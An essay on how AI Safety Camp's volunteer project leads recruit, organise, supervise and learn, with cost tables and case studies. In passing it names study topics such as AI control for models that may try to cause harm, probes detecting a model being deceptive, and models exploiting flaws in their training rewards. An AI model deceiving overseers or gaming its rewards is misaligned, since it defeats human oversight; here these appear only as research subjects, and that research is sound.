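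In early 2024 Linsefors knew of one participant in the previous edition who regretted joining, because they concluded they could have learned more by doing other things. Others may have been disappointed without saying so, and someone new to the field could enjoy a poorly conceived project without ever realizing it was flawed.

The organisers could help applicants with little extra work by publishing their main remaining doubt about each plan alongside it. They and the former leads have already read the drafts and should know the weak points. Leads might not like this, but applicants would have something specific to ask about in the interview.

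### The stricter review promised for the twelfth edition

Before the 2026 edition began, AI Safety Camp asked donors to fund more of its organisers' time so that they could guide applicants to examine their core assumptions. A few months later, it said the more rigorous review of assumptions planned for the twelfth edition would also help participants develop stronger research intuitions. This is the right place to put the effort because assumptions are what newcomers are least able to check.

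Going by Larkin's dates, the organisers should have chosen the projects for that edition by now. It is unclear whether they reviewed the proposals more strictly. Applications opened twelve days later than the year before, which would fit a longer review but could have many other causes. Better evidence would be the share of proposals they rejected, or examples of leads who dropped an assumption after talking to an organiser.

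## How leads choose volunteers and divide the work

Once AISC had accepted their projects for the 2026 edition, leads had seven weeks to find a team. In earlier editions, the organisers' reviewers judged the applications, which took more time than any other part of running the camp. The reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. The organisers let leads choose instead because leads usually know what sort of person they want to work with for three months.

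A volunteer's fit with a project can depend on specialised knowledge. Marcel Mir had just finished a master's in technology law, with a thesis on transparency under the EU's AI Act, and joined a 2024 team working on a way for AI companies to disclose their training data. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser, Mir described adapting the team's technical solution to European copyright and privacy law. A reviewer who knew only machine learning could easily have missed how useful that thesis was.

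The drawback of letting leads choose volunteers is that they have a strong incentive to pick whoever will help the project most, and that may be the applicant with the least to learn. An organiser filling places on a training programme might prefer a promising beginner.

### From the skills list to the final choice

Leads start from the skills they listed in their proposals, and those lists vary widely on AI Safety Camp's 2026 project page. Jobst Heitzig planned to design AI agents that try to increase human power instead of maximising some measure of what people want. Everyone on that team needed solid Python and a good understanding of Markov decision processes, a mathematical way of describing step-by-step choices, and most needed deep learning experience. Adrians Skapars was recruiting for a study of probes (simple classifiers that monitor what happens inside a model) and told applicants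 that the work "requires almost no background knowledge" beyond some Python and an idea of how these models work.

Some leads also select for attitude. Sean Herrington, whose team would map the assumptions behind predictions of human extinction, wanted people who could say when they had last changed their mind about something significant. Kallay excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." from the project on consumers' leverage because its goal was to align AI with the values of most humans. A year earlier, AI Safety Camp had warned leads that they might miss out on applicants if they selected for affinity with effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety. Excluding a whole group carries the same risk, and group membership is a poor guide to what one person values.

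*AI Safety Camp 2024* told applicants to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind, and said the organisers would help review applications only if a project received an overwhelming number. The organisers also encourage leads to prepare questions specific to the project. Skapars, for example, could ask how an applicant would check that a probe had learned to detect lying and not just the topics that models tend to lie about. Interviews follow in December, and then the lead makes the final choice.

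Leads accept most of the people they interview. For the 2025 edition they held 258 interviews, about eight per team, and the average team took five people. Some of the others probably joined another team or withdrew, so leads rejected fewer than three in eight of the people they interviewed.

### What a new interviewer is likely to miss

Few leads have published accounts of how they recruited. Chris Leong, who led a 2025 project on AI systems that give wise advice, praised the team's ideas and reading recommendations on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page but did not say how its members joined. The best guide to what goes wrong is therefore the experience of other inexperienced recruiters.

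Carlyle, writing for the website Dementia Researcher, notes that most academics starting a laboratory have never hired anyone, and that their institutions teach them how not to break the law but give little other advice. An AISC lead a year into a doctorate has probably had even less preparation.

A common mistake is to judge each application as a whole, so that a strong first answer affects how the lead reads the rest. The Existential Risk Alliance, which runs a summer fellowship for young researchers, took on 31 people from 631 applications and concluded in its *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) that one person should have marked all the answers to a given question. A lead working alone can do nearly the same by reading everyone's first answer, then everyone's second.

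New interviewers may also test applicants' knowledge when they should be checking reliability. Third Bit's *Hiring and Firing*, a lesson for people who run research software teams, opens with a manager who skips the interviews and hires a colleague's former student. Three months later the contractor has twice broken the team's tests, written no documentation and stopped answering email. The story is a teaching example, but an AISC lead could make the same mistake with a friend from an online course, and a half-hour conversation about neural networks wouldn't reveal the problem. The lead would learn more by asking what work the applicant has finished with other people and what other commitments they have in March.

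Signing up is weak evidence that someone will take part. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports 298 sign-ups and about 15 actual participants. That programme started two weeks late and was somewhat disorganised, so AISC leads needn't expect so large a drop-off. Its organiser also found that judging whether people were a good fit took several hours a day and required communication skills and an understanding of alignment research. An AISC lead has to find time for this in December, before the project officially begins.

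Tech Fleet's *How to Select Your Apprentices as a Lead*, advice for people running apprenticeship projects, suggests looking at how much effort candidates put into the application and whether they learned about the project. Both are sensible, though AISC's generic application doesn't ask for knowledge of a particular project. Even a careful lead who picks four or five people should expect to be wrong about one of them, and should divide the work so that one mistake doesn't make the whole project fail.

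### A team of four and a team of nine

Will Petillo's 2026 project was to model how countries might reach a treaty pausing AI development. AI Safety Camp's project page lists three roles: a modeller who also designs scenarios, a researcher, and a writer. The writer should be willing to learn the basics of the other two roles, and the modeller can learn the modelling method during the project. With one person in each role, the team has four members including Petillo, few enough for everyone to know what the others are doing.

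The project on AI safety evaluations, which would let experts who aren't engineers test AI systems, had eight places besides the lead's:

- one research manager, to coordinate the whole project
- three researchers, to set standards for evaluations and compare current practice with them
- three people to build the tools
- one person to persuade other researchers to use the tools

Nine people form 36 pairs. If the lead works through the research manager, the team needs only about twelve working links: one between lead and manager, three between the manager and the groups, three within each group of three, and two handovers, from research to tooling and from tooling to outreach. That is manageable, but it makes the project very dependent on the manager, a volunteer whom the lead has chosen after perhaps one conversation. The lead asked for strong project management skills but treated experience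 of managing interdisciplinary research as a bonus. If the manager leaves in February, the lead has to coordinate three groups on top of their other work.

The order of the work is also awkward, because the tool-builders were to turn the researchers' framework into software, and in January there was no framework. They could start by improving an existing prototype, but if the researchers took eight weeks to agree on standards, the tool-builders would have six weeks left to apply them. Until then, the outreach person would have little new to show anyone. Petillo's team also has to do some research before it can model or write, but its roles overlap enough that a writer can help with the reading in the meantime.

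A small team looks like the better choice for a first-time lead. A larger one is easier to run when members can work separately. In Ellen's writers' circle everyone writes their own piece, and in a project to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI each member contributes at least one script. If someone quits, the group loses only that person's contribution. Sahil, another 2026 lead, divided a project on why AI abilities are so uneven into tracks and shared them with two co-leads, so that no single person had to direct everyone.

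### What 140 hours buys

A volunteer who works ten hours a week for fourteen weeks puts in 140 hours, and a team of four puts in 560. Not all of that time goes into the project, because the ten hours include weekly team meetings and regular communication between meetings, according to *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*. The other figures below are rough assumptions about an ordinary team.

| Use of time | Assumption | Hours for four people |
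|---|---|---|
| Total promised | 10 hours a week for 14 weeks | 560 |
| Team meetings | 1.5 hours a week each | 84 |
| Messages and updates | 1 hour a week each | 56 |
| Onboarding | 15 hours each, which the lead spends explaining | 60 |
| Write-up and presentation | 20 hours each | 80 |
| Left for the project itself | | 280 |

Half the time is used up before anyone runs an experiment or reads a court case. The remaining 280 hours equal seven weeks of full-time work by one person. The lead will spend some of those hours checking the others' work, which at two hours a week leaves 252.

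The time left for the project depends heavily on whether members work the hours they promised. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Steiner put the work at about a hundred hours, though that was before the lead model. If each member of this team gave 100 hours instead of 140 and the overheads stayed the same, only 120 hours would be left for the project, so a drop of less than a third in effort would remove more than half of the useful work.

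The weekly minimum matters a lot for the same reason. In *AI Safety Camp 2024*, the organisers asked for only five hours a week over fifteen weeks, though individual projects could ask for more. A team of four that did the minimum would have had 300 hours, and on the assumptions above, overheads would have taken all but ten of them. Such a team would have had to work longer or spend less time on meetings and the write-up. The organisers returned to ten hours a week for 2025.

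By the same calculation, the nine-person evaluations team would have 630 hours left, or 560 if the research manager's share goes entirely on coordination. The lower figure is twice what the small team has, but the evaluations team has more than twice as many people.

### Holding a volunteer to a promise

People can apply to as many AISC projects as they like but may commit their ten hours to only one team, though they can still help others informally. While recruiting for the 2025 edition, an organiser explained that this was because people who had joined two teams in the past usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Leads, similarly, could submit two proposals for 2026 but, according to AISC, lead only one project.

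SPAR has no official limit on projects, but an organiser contacts anyone who has accepted more than 30 hours a week in total to make sure they can sustain it. AISC's rule is stricter but reasonable, because when a volunteer takes on too much, most of the harm falls on teammates who had planned around them. The rule doesn't stop people from overcommitting to a job or a degree. It also means that two leads may want the same applicant in December, so a sensible lead keeps a reserve list.

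Stipends do little to keep volunteers on a project. AI Safety Camp called them a "commitment device" when it raised funds for 2026, and offered them only to participants who said the money would help their work. The rates were $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member, or about $11 and $7 an hour over 140 hours. The organisers prioritised leads, then members in low-income countries, then everyone else, and for the 2025 edition they had no money for the last group. An extra $7 an hour is hardly a reason for someone in London to stay, though in a poorer country it may replace a side job. Leong said the lead's stipend had eased money worries and left more attention for the project, which is a good reason to pay it but not quite the same as commitment. Williams, who had also led a project, thought it was reasonable to doubt that stipends made sense at all.

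Teams starting in January 2027 may have to manage without stipends. The basic budget AI Safety Camp published for the twelfth edition includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing power but doesn't mention stipends.

The remaining motives are mostly interest in the subject, the hope of having finished work to show an employer, and not wanting to let the others down. The last can be quite strong. Leong said that on several occasions the weekly meetings prompted work that would otherwise have waited until the next day. Leong was the lead, but members who have to tell four colleagues that they did nothing that week presumably feel much the same.

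When a volunteer stops working, the lead has few options. The manager in Third Bit's story needed six weeks of paperwork to remove the contractor. An AISC lead can dismiss a volunteer in one call, but has no salary to withhold and usually no reference that an employer would care much about. The 2026 call for leads has no procedure for these cases. A lead can ask what has changed, give the person a smaller task, pass the work to someone else, or ask them to leave. Leaving them off the paper is fair only if the team agreed on the criteria for authorship at the start.

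Volunteers who drop out partway through are hard to replace. Suppose one member of the four-person team leaves after five weeks. The project loses 90 promised hours, and the time left for the work itself falls from 280 hours to a little over 210, because the others still have to write everything up. The applicants the lead turned down in December have made other plans, and a newcomer in late February would need onboarding with less than nine weeks left. The lead usually does better to cut the project down to the least ambitious version in the proposal. To spot dropouts early, a lead might give everyone a small task due in the second week, when somebody on the reserve list may still be free.

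## How leads direct the work and who checks them

After the opening weekend, AISC expected the 2026 teams to meet weekly and left them to arrange the rest of their hours. In *Apply to lead a project*, their call for leads for the 2024 edition, Linsefors and Ellen wrote that the project was "totally in your hands" and that they were "just there at the start".

A lead spends three months making decisions that no senior researcher has to approve. Most are easy to reverse, such as the time of the weekly meeting, which the lead can change if somebody complains. The serious mistakes are the ones nobody on the team recognises until most of the three months have passed.

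### From a plan to a first result

A project plan can be good enough for admission in October and still be too broad when work starts in January. Shivam Raval's 2025 team wanted to work on AI control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Experiments in that field need a lot of software, so the team first tested whether a probe of a model's internal activity could detect when the model was being deceptive. According to AI Safety Camp's list of 2025 results, the team submitted a paper to a workshop by mid-February, about six weeks after starting. They then spent two months on further experiments, such as comparing types of probe and testing how far the results depended on how they had filtered their data.

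A lead who has never run a project may leave the research question broad because all of it seems interesting. The warning sign is a team that has plenty of notes after a month but can't name a result that would answer any part of the question. Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team meant to study variations on the quantilizer, an algorithm that picks at random from the better options instead of taking the top-scoring one, as a safeguard against a badly specified goal. The members ended up spending most of their time on the philosophy of agents and on toy examples, and a second team built and tested quantilizers in 2025. The first project may still have been worthwhile, since its members published a post on what they learned and one of them, Benjamin Kolb, led the second team.

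An inexperienced lead can easily give an untested volunteer a job that everyone else depends on, then not check it for three weeks. The lead notices the mistake when other members start waiting, and then has to take over the job. Lovkush Agarwal's 2025 team, which wanted to automate some AI safety research, divided its work sensibly. Members first studied an existing system, the company Sakana's AI Scientist, and split into three groups only in the later weeks.

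Weekly meetings are harder to run well than they look, because it is hard for the lead to tell whether a volunteer is stuck or just slow. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which gives an experienced supervisor's criteria for good work, describes a researcher who discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. This researcher has so many results that an hour a week with the supervisor feels too short. An AISC volunteer in an ordinary team of four has about five hours a week for the project itself, so a full day's work takes more than a week and a half. The volunteer can come to a meeting with nothing new and still be on track.

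A new lead may accept "nearly there" as an update three weeks in a row, and later discover that the code never worked. According to *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders*, poor managers reward people for reporting that everything is going to plan, whereas people in a healthy team report negative results openly and promptly. Volunteers who keep going mainly because they don't want to let the others down have an extra reason to hide bad news. A lead can make bad news harder to hide by asking to see the unfinished chart or draft each week instead of asking how it is going.

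### Results that look better than they are

A new method needs a baseline to compare it with, and choosing a weak one is one of the easiest mistakes for a beginner to make. Raval's team compared its probes with a language model asked to judge whether the text was deceptive, and the two performed about equally well. This baseline was useful because most people without a probe would ask a model. Almost any probe would have looked impressive if the team had compared it only with random guessing.

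Kolb's 2025 team also compared its quantilizers with a serious baseline, the common approach of training a model to score well while penalising it for straying from some reference behaviour. The quantilizers did better in both of the team's test setups, one for each kind of task it studied. The team had found suitable setups hard to come by. Comparisons like this can still mislead if a team spends far more time tuning its own method than tuning the baseline. The error shows when somebody else tunes the baseline properly and the advantage disappears, often months after the team has broken up.

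Another danger is that nobody tries to disprove a team's result. Claire Short's 2025 team found small correlations between human brain signals and activity inside GPT-2, an old language model. If a team compared five kinds of brain wave with each of a model's twelve layers, about three of the sixty comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An experienced supervisor would ask early how many comparisons the team had made and whether the pattern held in new data.

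In the same edition, Roland Pihlakas's team simulated two people with identical values who competed for an assistant's help. Each had an equal chance of getting it, yet one stabilised and the other collapsed. The team thought this might mean that small early differences have lasting effects. That may be right, but luck alone will often lead to different outcomes, so it would be more useful to know how often one person collapses over hundreds of runs.

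Short's team wrote that it needed more experiments to verify its correlations, and Pihlakas's team wrote that it needed more trials. These caveats protect readers, but it would have helped the teams more if someone had raised the same doubts in February, when they still had time to do the extra runs.

### Changing course and writing up

Several 2025 teams worked on a different question from the one they had advertised. Sohaib Imran had planned to test whether models are more likely to exploit flaws in their training rewards after reading descriptions of those flaws. His team instead measured whether larger models revise their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, and found that they do. Alice Rigg's team had planned to study models with an unusually simple internal structure. It instead studied how ordinary models plan ahead and what a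 popular interpretability tool fails to capture, and reported that one line of this work had stalled and another was inconclusive.

Changing course is often right, but a late change leaves little time for the new question. A team of four has about 20 hours a week for the project. If a new question takes 40 hours of reading and preparation, the team has 160 hours left to work on it if it switches after four weeks, but only 60 if it switches after nine. A lead who has never abandoned a project may wait too long, especially because the original idea was usually their own. A final presentation made up mostly of plans is a sign that this has happened. As a precaution, a team can agree at the opening weekend on a result it must have by early February, and switch if it doesn't have it by then.

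Writing up is the stage that most often takes longer than leads expect, and experience doesn't always help. Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, led a 2023 review of how the brain represents human values. It covered eight levels, from chemical transmitters to social behaviour. When the edition ended, the team was still reading and expected to need a few more months for the report. One member's shorter piece on the difference between wanting and liking came out as a post.

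Teams may also claim too much. Masaharu Mizumoto's 2025 team, which hopes to build a virtuous AI system, reported that it had shown virtue ethics to be superior to the other main ethical theories. Philosophers have long argued about this, and an outside reader would surely have asked the team to weaken the claim.

### Whether taking part makes up for inexperience

In the 2024 discussion of AISC's funding, Linsefors herself asked how projects could go well if inexperienced people were leading inexperienced people. She said that this was not a trivial question and that the new format was largely an attempt to answer it. She argued that leading one planned project is easier than general mentoring, which also requires working out what a particular newcomer needs. The format also requires leads to do part of the work themselves. Linsefors admitted that this takes more of their time, but thought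 it made projects go better.

Leads direct a project better when they do some of the work themselves. A lead who has cleaned some of the data knows which rows the team discarded, and one who has written to a dozen legislators knows how few reply. Such a lead can answer a question the same evening and tell when a task is harder than it looked. For a well-planned project that mainly needs someone to keep it moving, an active beginner may well be better than an expert who attends once a month.

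A lead who takes part in the work doesn't give the team an independent check. The lead chose the question, approved the method, perhaps wrote some of the code, and would like the result to be true. A lead who doesn't know that a baseline is weak won't find out by spending another ten hours a week on the project. Suppose a lead misses 40% of the serious errors in a project. A second person who also misses 40%, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share missed to 16%, while a second look by the lead would leave it close to 40%.

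Team members can supply some of this independence. Just before the 2023 edition, Paul Bricman had tried to train a language model to be more rational by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. His team spent the camp asking whether winning debates was a good stand-in for seeking the truth. Using its own tests and earlier work in philosophy, the team found fundamental problems with the original proposal. The volunteers provided a good check on Bricman's idea, but he had invited it by making those doubts the subject of the project. Newcomers who were picked by a lead and joined to help with that lead's idea would find it harder to raise such doubts.

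Participation achieves more in projects that get quick outside feedback. AI Safety Camp's project page lists a 2026 team that set out to start a YouTube channel and reach 1,000 subscribers. If the videos are dull, the lead will find out within weeks, even without a supervisor. A flawed experiment gives the lead no such feedback, because it can look exactly like a good one.

### What the organisers provide once work begins

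In early 2024 the organisers published two sample budgets for an online edition. Under the $58,000 budget, two organisers would work for four months and do only what was needed to start the programme, with no continuous support for teams during their projects. Under the $313,000 budget, most of which was for stipends, three organisers would work for six months and could give more support overall.

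AI Safety Camp has since had to manage on something closer to the cheaper budget. While fundraising for 2026, it reported raising about $103,000 over the previous twelve months. It had set aside up to $64,000 for stipends in the 2025 edition, which would leave about $39,000 for everything else. That is less than the $56,000 for salaries in the cheaper budget, though the organisers also had some money left from earlier camps. If they had found the money for a third organiser in 2026, that person would have helped evaluate technical proposals and run events.

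In its call for 2026 leads, AI Safety Camp promised help with proposals and recruitment and planned an opening weekend and a closing conference, but it described no duties for organisers in the fourteen weeks between. The basic budget for the twelfth edition does include "project support", part of which is money for tools and computing power. This is an improvement on 2024, when the organisers couldn't reimburse computing costs at all, and the money may pay for the extra runs that a fair baseline requires. The organisers also planned a stricter review of research assumptions for the twelfth edition, but it takes place at the application stage, when they provide most of their help.

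In comments on a fundraiser for AISC, Nell Watson, who has led several projects, praised the programme's "incredible structure and support", and Kanad Chakrabarti, who was then taking part in a third edition, called the organisers really supportive. Their accounts suggest that organisers help people who ask, though an inexperienced lead may not know when to ask. Neither commenter mentions an organiser checking a result.

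Outsiders are sure to see the work only at the end of the programme. In 2024, AI Safety Camp invited anyone to watch the final presentations on Zoom. Each team had ten minutes, and after every five or six talks the audience could ask questions in breakout rooms. A sharp listener might spot a weak baseline there, but by then the programme is over, and the team will fix it only if they are willing to carry on.

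Teams have to arrange any earlier check themselves. Raval's team got one by submitting to a workshop in February. The team was also lucky that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a similar study at about the same time and reached a similar conclusion.

### Projects without a lead

Nicholas Kees Dupuis led a 2023 project called Cyborgism, on using language models to extend human thinking. Dupuis fell ill right at the start and afterwards often had to put other commitments first. The eleven team members carried on with six smaller projects, several of which had a leader of their own:

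- a tool that predicted the comments a post would get on a research forum
- a plugin that asked people questions while they took notes
- a way to steer a model's writing towards a chosen goal
- an attempt to give a large model the benefits of fine-tuning (further training) done only on a small one
- two posts written with heavy use of GPT
- an entry for a writing contest

Four outside collaborators helped. One, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, gave the team continuing advice on how to prompt the models.

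The volunteers produced an impressive amount, partly because the topic split easily into pieces and partly because people with relevant experience were available. They were weaker at tying the pieces together. The members' final account lists tools, experiments and posts, but no test of whether the tools had helped anyone think better. GPT-4 wrote most of that account, so it is hard to know how much weight to give its praise that the participants "went above and beyond". Chakrabarti, who wrote the two posts, kept coming back to AISC, which is better evidence of a good experience.

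Teams that break up when their lead disappears are less likely to write about what happened. A few of AISC's 2024 projects were cancelled, and some of them may have broken up this way. Cyborgism shows that a team can survive without its lead, but not how often this happens.

The organisers don't let a project start without a lead. When they opened the 2025 edition to applicants, two projects had a plan but no lead, and the organisers noted beside each that it needed one to go ahead. People took on both. The first project was to write a policy paper on how to pause any training run larger than GPT-4's. A team of seven, with Joep Meindertsma listed first, studied the supply chain for AI training to find points where governments could intervene.

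The second project changed more. The original plan was to get a million people a week to watch video advertisements in which experts, celebrities and ordinary workers explained why AI must be stopped. Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner made short videos, and they also handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people. Two people could do that, but reaching a million viewers a week was probably never realistic for a team of volunteers. A lead who inherits an idea may scale it back more easily than the person who thought of it would.

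### What each remedy would catch

Teams could add supervision in several ways. The costs below are rough estimates for one fourteen-week project, with the manager's pay set at $7,000 a month, the figure AISC used in its 2024 budgets.

| Remedy | Cost per project | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser | 6 hours of an expert's time | Weak baselines, work others have already done | Problems the lead doesn't mention |
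| Co-lead | 1–2 hours a week of extra coordination | An absent lead, stalled tasks | Mistaken beliefs the two leads share |
| Review by another team | 8 volunteer hours | Unclear claims, results that won't reproduce | Errors that only a specialist would notice |
| Paid manager, one hour a week | About $600 | Dropouts, late changes of course | Bad research, unless the manager is a researcher |

An independent adviser is the most direct remedy for a lack of research judgement. Ellen's 2025 project aimed to prove mathematically that sufficiently advanced AI could not be contained. Forrest Landry supervised it, and Anders Sandberg led the research. Most teams have far less senior help, but Landry had devised the argument the team was trying to prove, and Sandberg had written with him before. The team eventually made a more modest claim, describing its work as a first step towards understanding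 how the resources needed to control an AI agent grow. A sceptic with no stake in the argument would still have been a better check, and the review might have taken only an afternoon.

Co-leads mainly protect a team against a lead's absence. A 2025 project on new kinds of AI interface had sixteen people, including two co-leads and two facilitators. If one co-lead had fallen ill as Dupuis did, the other could have taken over the next day. But the project was trying out an unconventional research method, and two people who both believe in a method are unlikely to discover that it doesn't work.

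AISC could set up reviews between teams without finding new experts. The American half of Kola Ayonrinde's 2025 team did something similar on a smaller scale, with members mostly running their own projects and meeting weekly to discuss them. Two volunteers from one team might each spend four hours in February trying to reproduce another team's main result, which would take about 3% of the 280 hours a team of four has for its project. The reviewers would also be beginners, but they wouldn't have become attached to the result by working on it for a month.

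A full-time manager for each team would be too expensive. Even a manager working ten hours a week, as a volunteer does, would cost about $6,100 per project, or $165,000 for 27 projects, which is more than the whole basic budget for the twelfth edition. The 2026 project on AI safety evaluations tried to fill the role with a volunteer. One paid manager shared among all the teams, at an hour a week each, would cost about $16,500. That person would notice if a team had stopped producing work, but would need research experience to notice that its experiment was badly designed.

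The most cost-effective combination is probably a review by another team around the fifth week and a call with an independent adviser soon after. By then a team should have something to examine and still have time to change course. At six hours per project, advising 27 teams would take 162 hours of expert time, or about a month of one person's work. Experts are scarce, but preventing a wasted project is a better use of their time than many others. A co-lead is also worth having, mostly as insurance.

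### What AI agents change

In 2025, AISC teams were still studying whether AI could do research. A team led by Egg Syntax gave language models invented worlds with unfamiliar laws and found that the leading models could work out the laws by forming and testing hypotheses, though not reliably. A lead can now give much of the team's routine work to an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

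OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. These figures are for OpenAI's own agents, working for professional researchers who chose what to give them, so an AISC team should expect somewhat different results.

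A task of two to four hours is most of a volunteer's weekly work on a project. If an agent can do nearly half of such tasks in an afternoon, leads have less reason to recruit people just to write scripts or tidy data. Volunteers can spend more of their time on work that depends on dealing with people. One 2026 team set out to contact hundreds of artists, teachers, religious leaders and others who campaign against harms from AI, and Al Ramiah wanted volunteers with interviewing experience. An agent can draft the first email, but a coalition needs people who will stay involved after the reply. In technical projects, volunteers will increasingly decide what to ask the agent for and check what it returns.

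Checking an agent's work puts more pressure on the lead's judgement. Suppose a team gives an agent twenty tasks in a week and it completes nine. Some of the other eleven will fail visibly, but others may look finished. Checking all twenty at half an hour each would take ten hours, half the time a team of four has for the project that week. A lead in a hurry will check less. When a volunteer writes the analysis, at least one person has thought about every line, which may not be true when an agent writes it.

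The lead of a 2026 project on the preferences of language models reasonably allowed members to use AI coding tools where appropriate if they were open about it, but required them to deliver robust, tested solutions. Tests catch code that does the wrong thing but not correct code that answers a badly chosen question, and choosing the question remains the lead's job.

Agents also make some common mistakes easier to avoid. An agent can tune the rival method as carefully as the team's own, rerun a simulation three hundred times overnight, or try to reproduce a result from the write-up alone. It can also shorten the preparation for a new question, so changing course late sets the team back less. But a lead who doesn't know that one run of a simulation proves little will just get the same unreliable result sooner.

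Most AISC leads will also have to ration their team's use of agents and decide which experiments are worth paying for, because a team in the twelfth edition can expect at most $1,000 for the whole project. By comparison, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and according to Udinmwen the heaviest users reached $23,000.

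## What leads and team members learn

Leading a project may teach people to manage research better, which would be a reason to let inexperienced people lead even when their first projects go badly. Linsefors made a similar case for AISC as a whole in early 2024. She said most of the programme's value comes from participants gaining skills, so its research output is a poor measure of that value.

However, hardly anyone has measured those skills. About fifteen former participants have publicly described what they got out of AISC, mostly in comments on its fundraisers. These accounts are good evidence of what they valued but weak evidence of what they can now do. Education researchers have also studied how people learn from slightly more experienced colleagues in university laboratories, which resemble an AISC team in some ways.

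### What a lead gets to practise

In one edition a lead practises at least five skills that research managers need. Some of them come with much better feedback than others.

| Skill | Practice in one edition | How the lead finds out about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping a project | One plan, usually in two drafts | Organisers comment in October, or the team falls behind by March |
| Hiring | About eight interviews | A recruit drops out or does poor work |
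| Delegation | New tasks every week | A task comes back late or broken, often within two weeks |
| Giving feedback | Weekly | Members keep making the same error, though few will complain |
| Deciding to stop or change course | Once or twice at most | Hard to tell, because the lead never sees how the other choice would have gone |

Leads probably improve fastest at delegation, because they do it every week and soon see the result. Delegation is harder with volunteers. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an organiser of Oxford's group calls managing fellow students "inherently awkward", because nobody had signed up to have a boss. People did excellent work on things that excited them, but no one was keen to put up posters or keep track of emails with the university. An AISC lead will have the same trouble finding people to clean data and format references, and has three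 months to learn which jobs to delegate and which to do alone.

Hiring is much harder to learn this way. A lead who takes five people per edition can compare a first impression of each with their later work, but can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have been better. After three editions, the lead has seen only fifteen recruits.

Leads learn least from practice when they can't see their mistakes. Suppose a lead spends three months testing a public message about AI risk on 200 people who follow AI safety accounts online, and most of them find it persuasive. The lead gets practice running a survey and comes away believing that the message works. If someone who knew about surveys had pointed out early on that these people already agreed with the message, the lead would have learned how to choose a sample. Leads get plenty of feedback on how they manage schedules and people, but they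 mostly get feedback on research decisions only if a teammate knows more than they do.

### What leads say they gained

Leong, who led the 2025 project on wise AI advisers, wrote the most detailed account in a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser. Leong began with imitation learning, a technique in which a model learns by copying examples, but came to think that wise advisers in general were a better subject. Leong also decided to use a background in movement building to try to establish the topic as a branch of AI safety, as well as researching it. Some of what Leong learned about scoping a project came from teammates, who suggested ideas and reading that Leong says would not have come up otherwise.

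The novelist Karl von Wendt joined a team in 2022 and led one in 2023. He wrote that in both roles he had learned a tremendous amount about AI safety, the technology and outreach. He gave particular credit to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he met through the camp and who changed the way he looks at AI. Kokotajlo had supplied the idea for the 2022 project, a tabletop game about alignment, so this benefit seems to come from the 2022 edition, when established people proposed the topics. It is therefore little evidence of what von Wendt learned by leading.

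Tristan Williams was glad to have turned an idea into a real project. Watson, who has been a lead in several editions, called the connections instrumental to later research.

These four leads mostly talk about direction, knowledge and contacts. None mentions getting better at interviewing, delegating or running a meeting, although practice at running a team is a large part of the case for the lead model. They may have improved without thinking it worth telling donors about.

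### From team member to lead, and afterwards

At least six people, including Leong and von Wendt, have joined an AISC team and later led one or signed up to. Orpheus Lummis took part in 2024 and was about to lead in 2025 when commenting on the fundraiser. Kolb was on Gillen's quantilizer team before leading the later one. Herrington was on Petillo's 2025 team, which compared ways of thinking about language models, and became a lead in 2026, as García Toro did.

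Of these paths, Kolb's gives the most reason to hope that AISC trains its own leads, because the second project took up practical work that the first had barely reached. Herrington and García Toro changed subject, so whatever they carried over was probably more general, such as how much a part-time team gets done in a week. Others, such as Chakrabarti, return without leading. Danilo Naiff, a member of Gillen's 2023 team, was on the 23-person interpretability project in 2025.

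There are fewer public examples of what leads do next. Kralisch led a project and later reviewed other people's proposals as an organiser. That is clearly a management role, but he got it from the programme where he had led. Leong named two later opportunities that leading may have helped with: meetings with well-known figures in effective altruism, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, and a place on the ERA Fellowship, a research programme for people early in their careers. Leong said there was no way of knowing how much AISC had contributed. Fellows are also still in training, so the place doesn't show that leading prepared Leong to manage others.

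JJ Hepburn is a better example of someone moving into management, but the example predates the lead model. Hepburn took part in the camp's third edition, helped to organise the fourth, and then joined Linsefors at AI Safety Support, an organisation for people trying to enter the field. Hepburn estimates that the camp led to full-time work in AI safety at least 18 months sooner. Hepburn seems to have learned to organise through practice, and AISC now offers very few people that opportunity.

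AISC's fundraiser lists dozens of jobs that its alumni later took. The list doesn't separate leads from team members, so it can't show whether leading a project prepares people for management any better than joining as a team member does.

### What team members report

Team members practise research tasks and teamwork, but they get little practice at choosing a research question unless their lead leaves it open. Volunteers who want to learn how to choose one usually have to come back as leads.

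Mir, who joined the 2024 team on disclosing training data, called AISC a first chance to work on AI governance. The project began as a simple technical answer to one requirement of the EU's AI Act and grew into a submission to the EU's AI Office. By the time of the fundraiser, Mir was giving feedback on the EU's code of practice for AI developers and was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. Mir's knowledge of European law came from a degree rather than AISC, which mainly gave Mir a chance to apply that knowledge and demonstrate it. Mir similarly described the programme as a chance for graduates and career-changers to prove themselves.

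Most of the other favourable accounts from editions with project leads are also about getting started. Gil, who took part in 2023, guessed that full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later without the project. Kai Williams described AISC as a way into AI safety that probably wouldn't have existed otherwise. Two of Tristan Williams's team members turned to AI safety, and one told him that the project was a significant part of that step. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's later fundraiser, Leklem said the 2026 project had done a lot to encourage a move out of government and into AI safety full time. Leklem wrote this while still on the project, so the comment covers motivation but not what Leklem had learned by the end.

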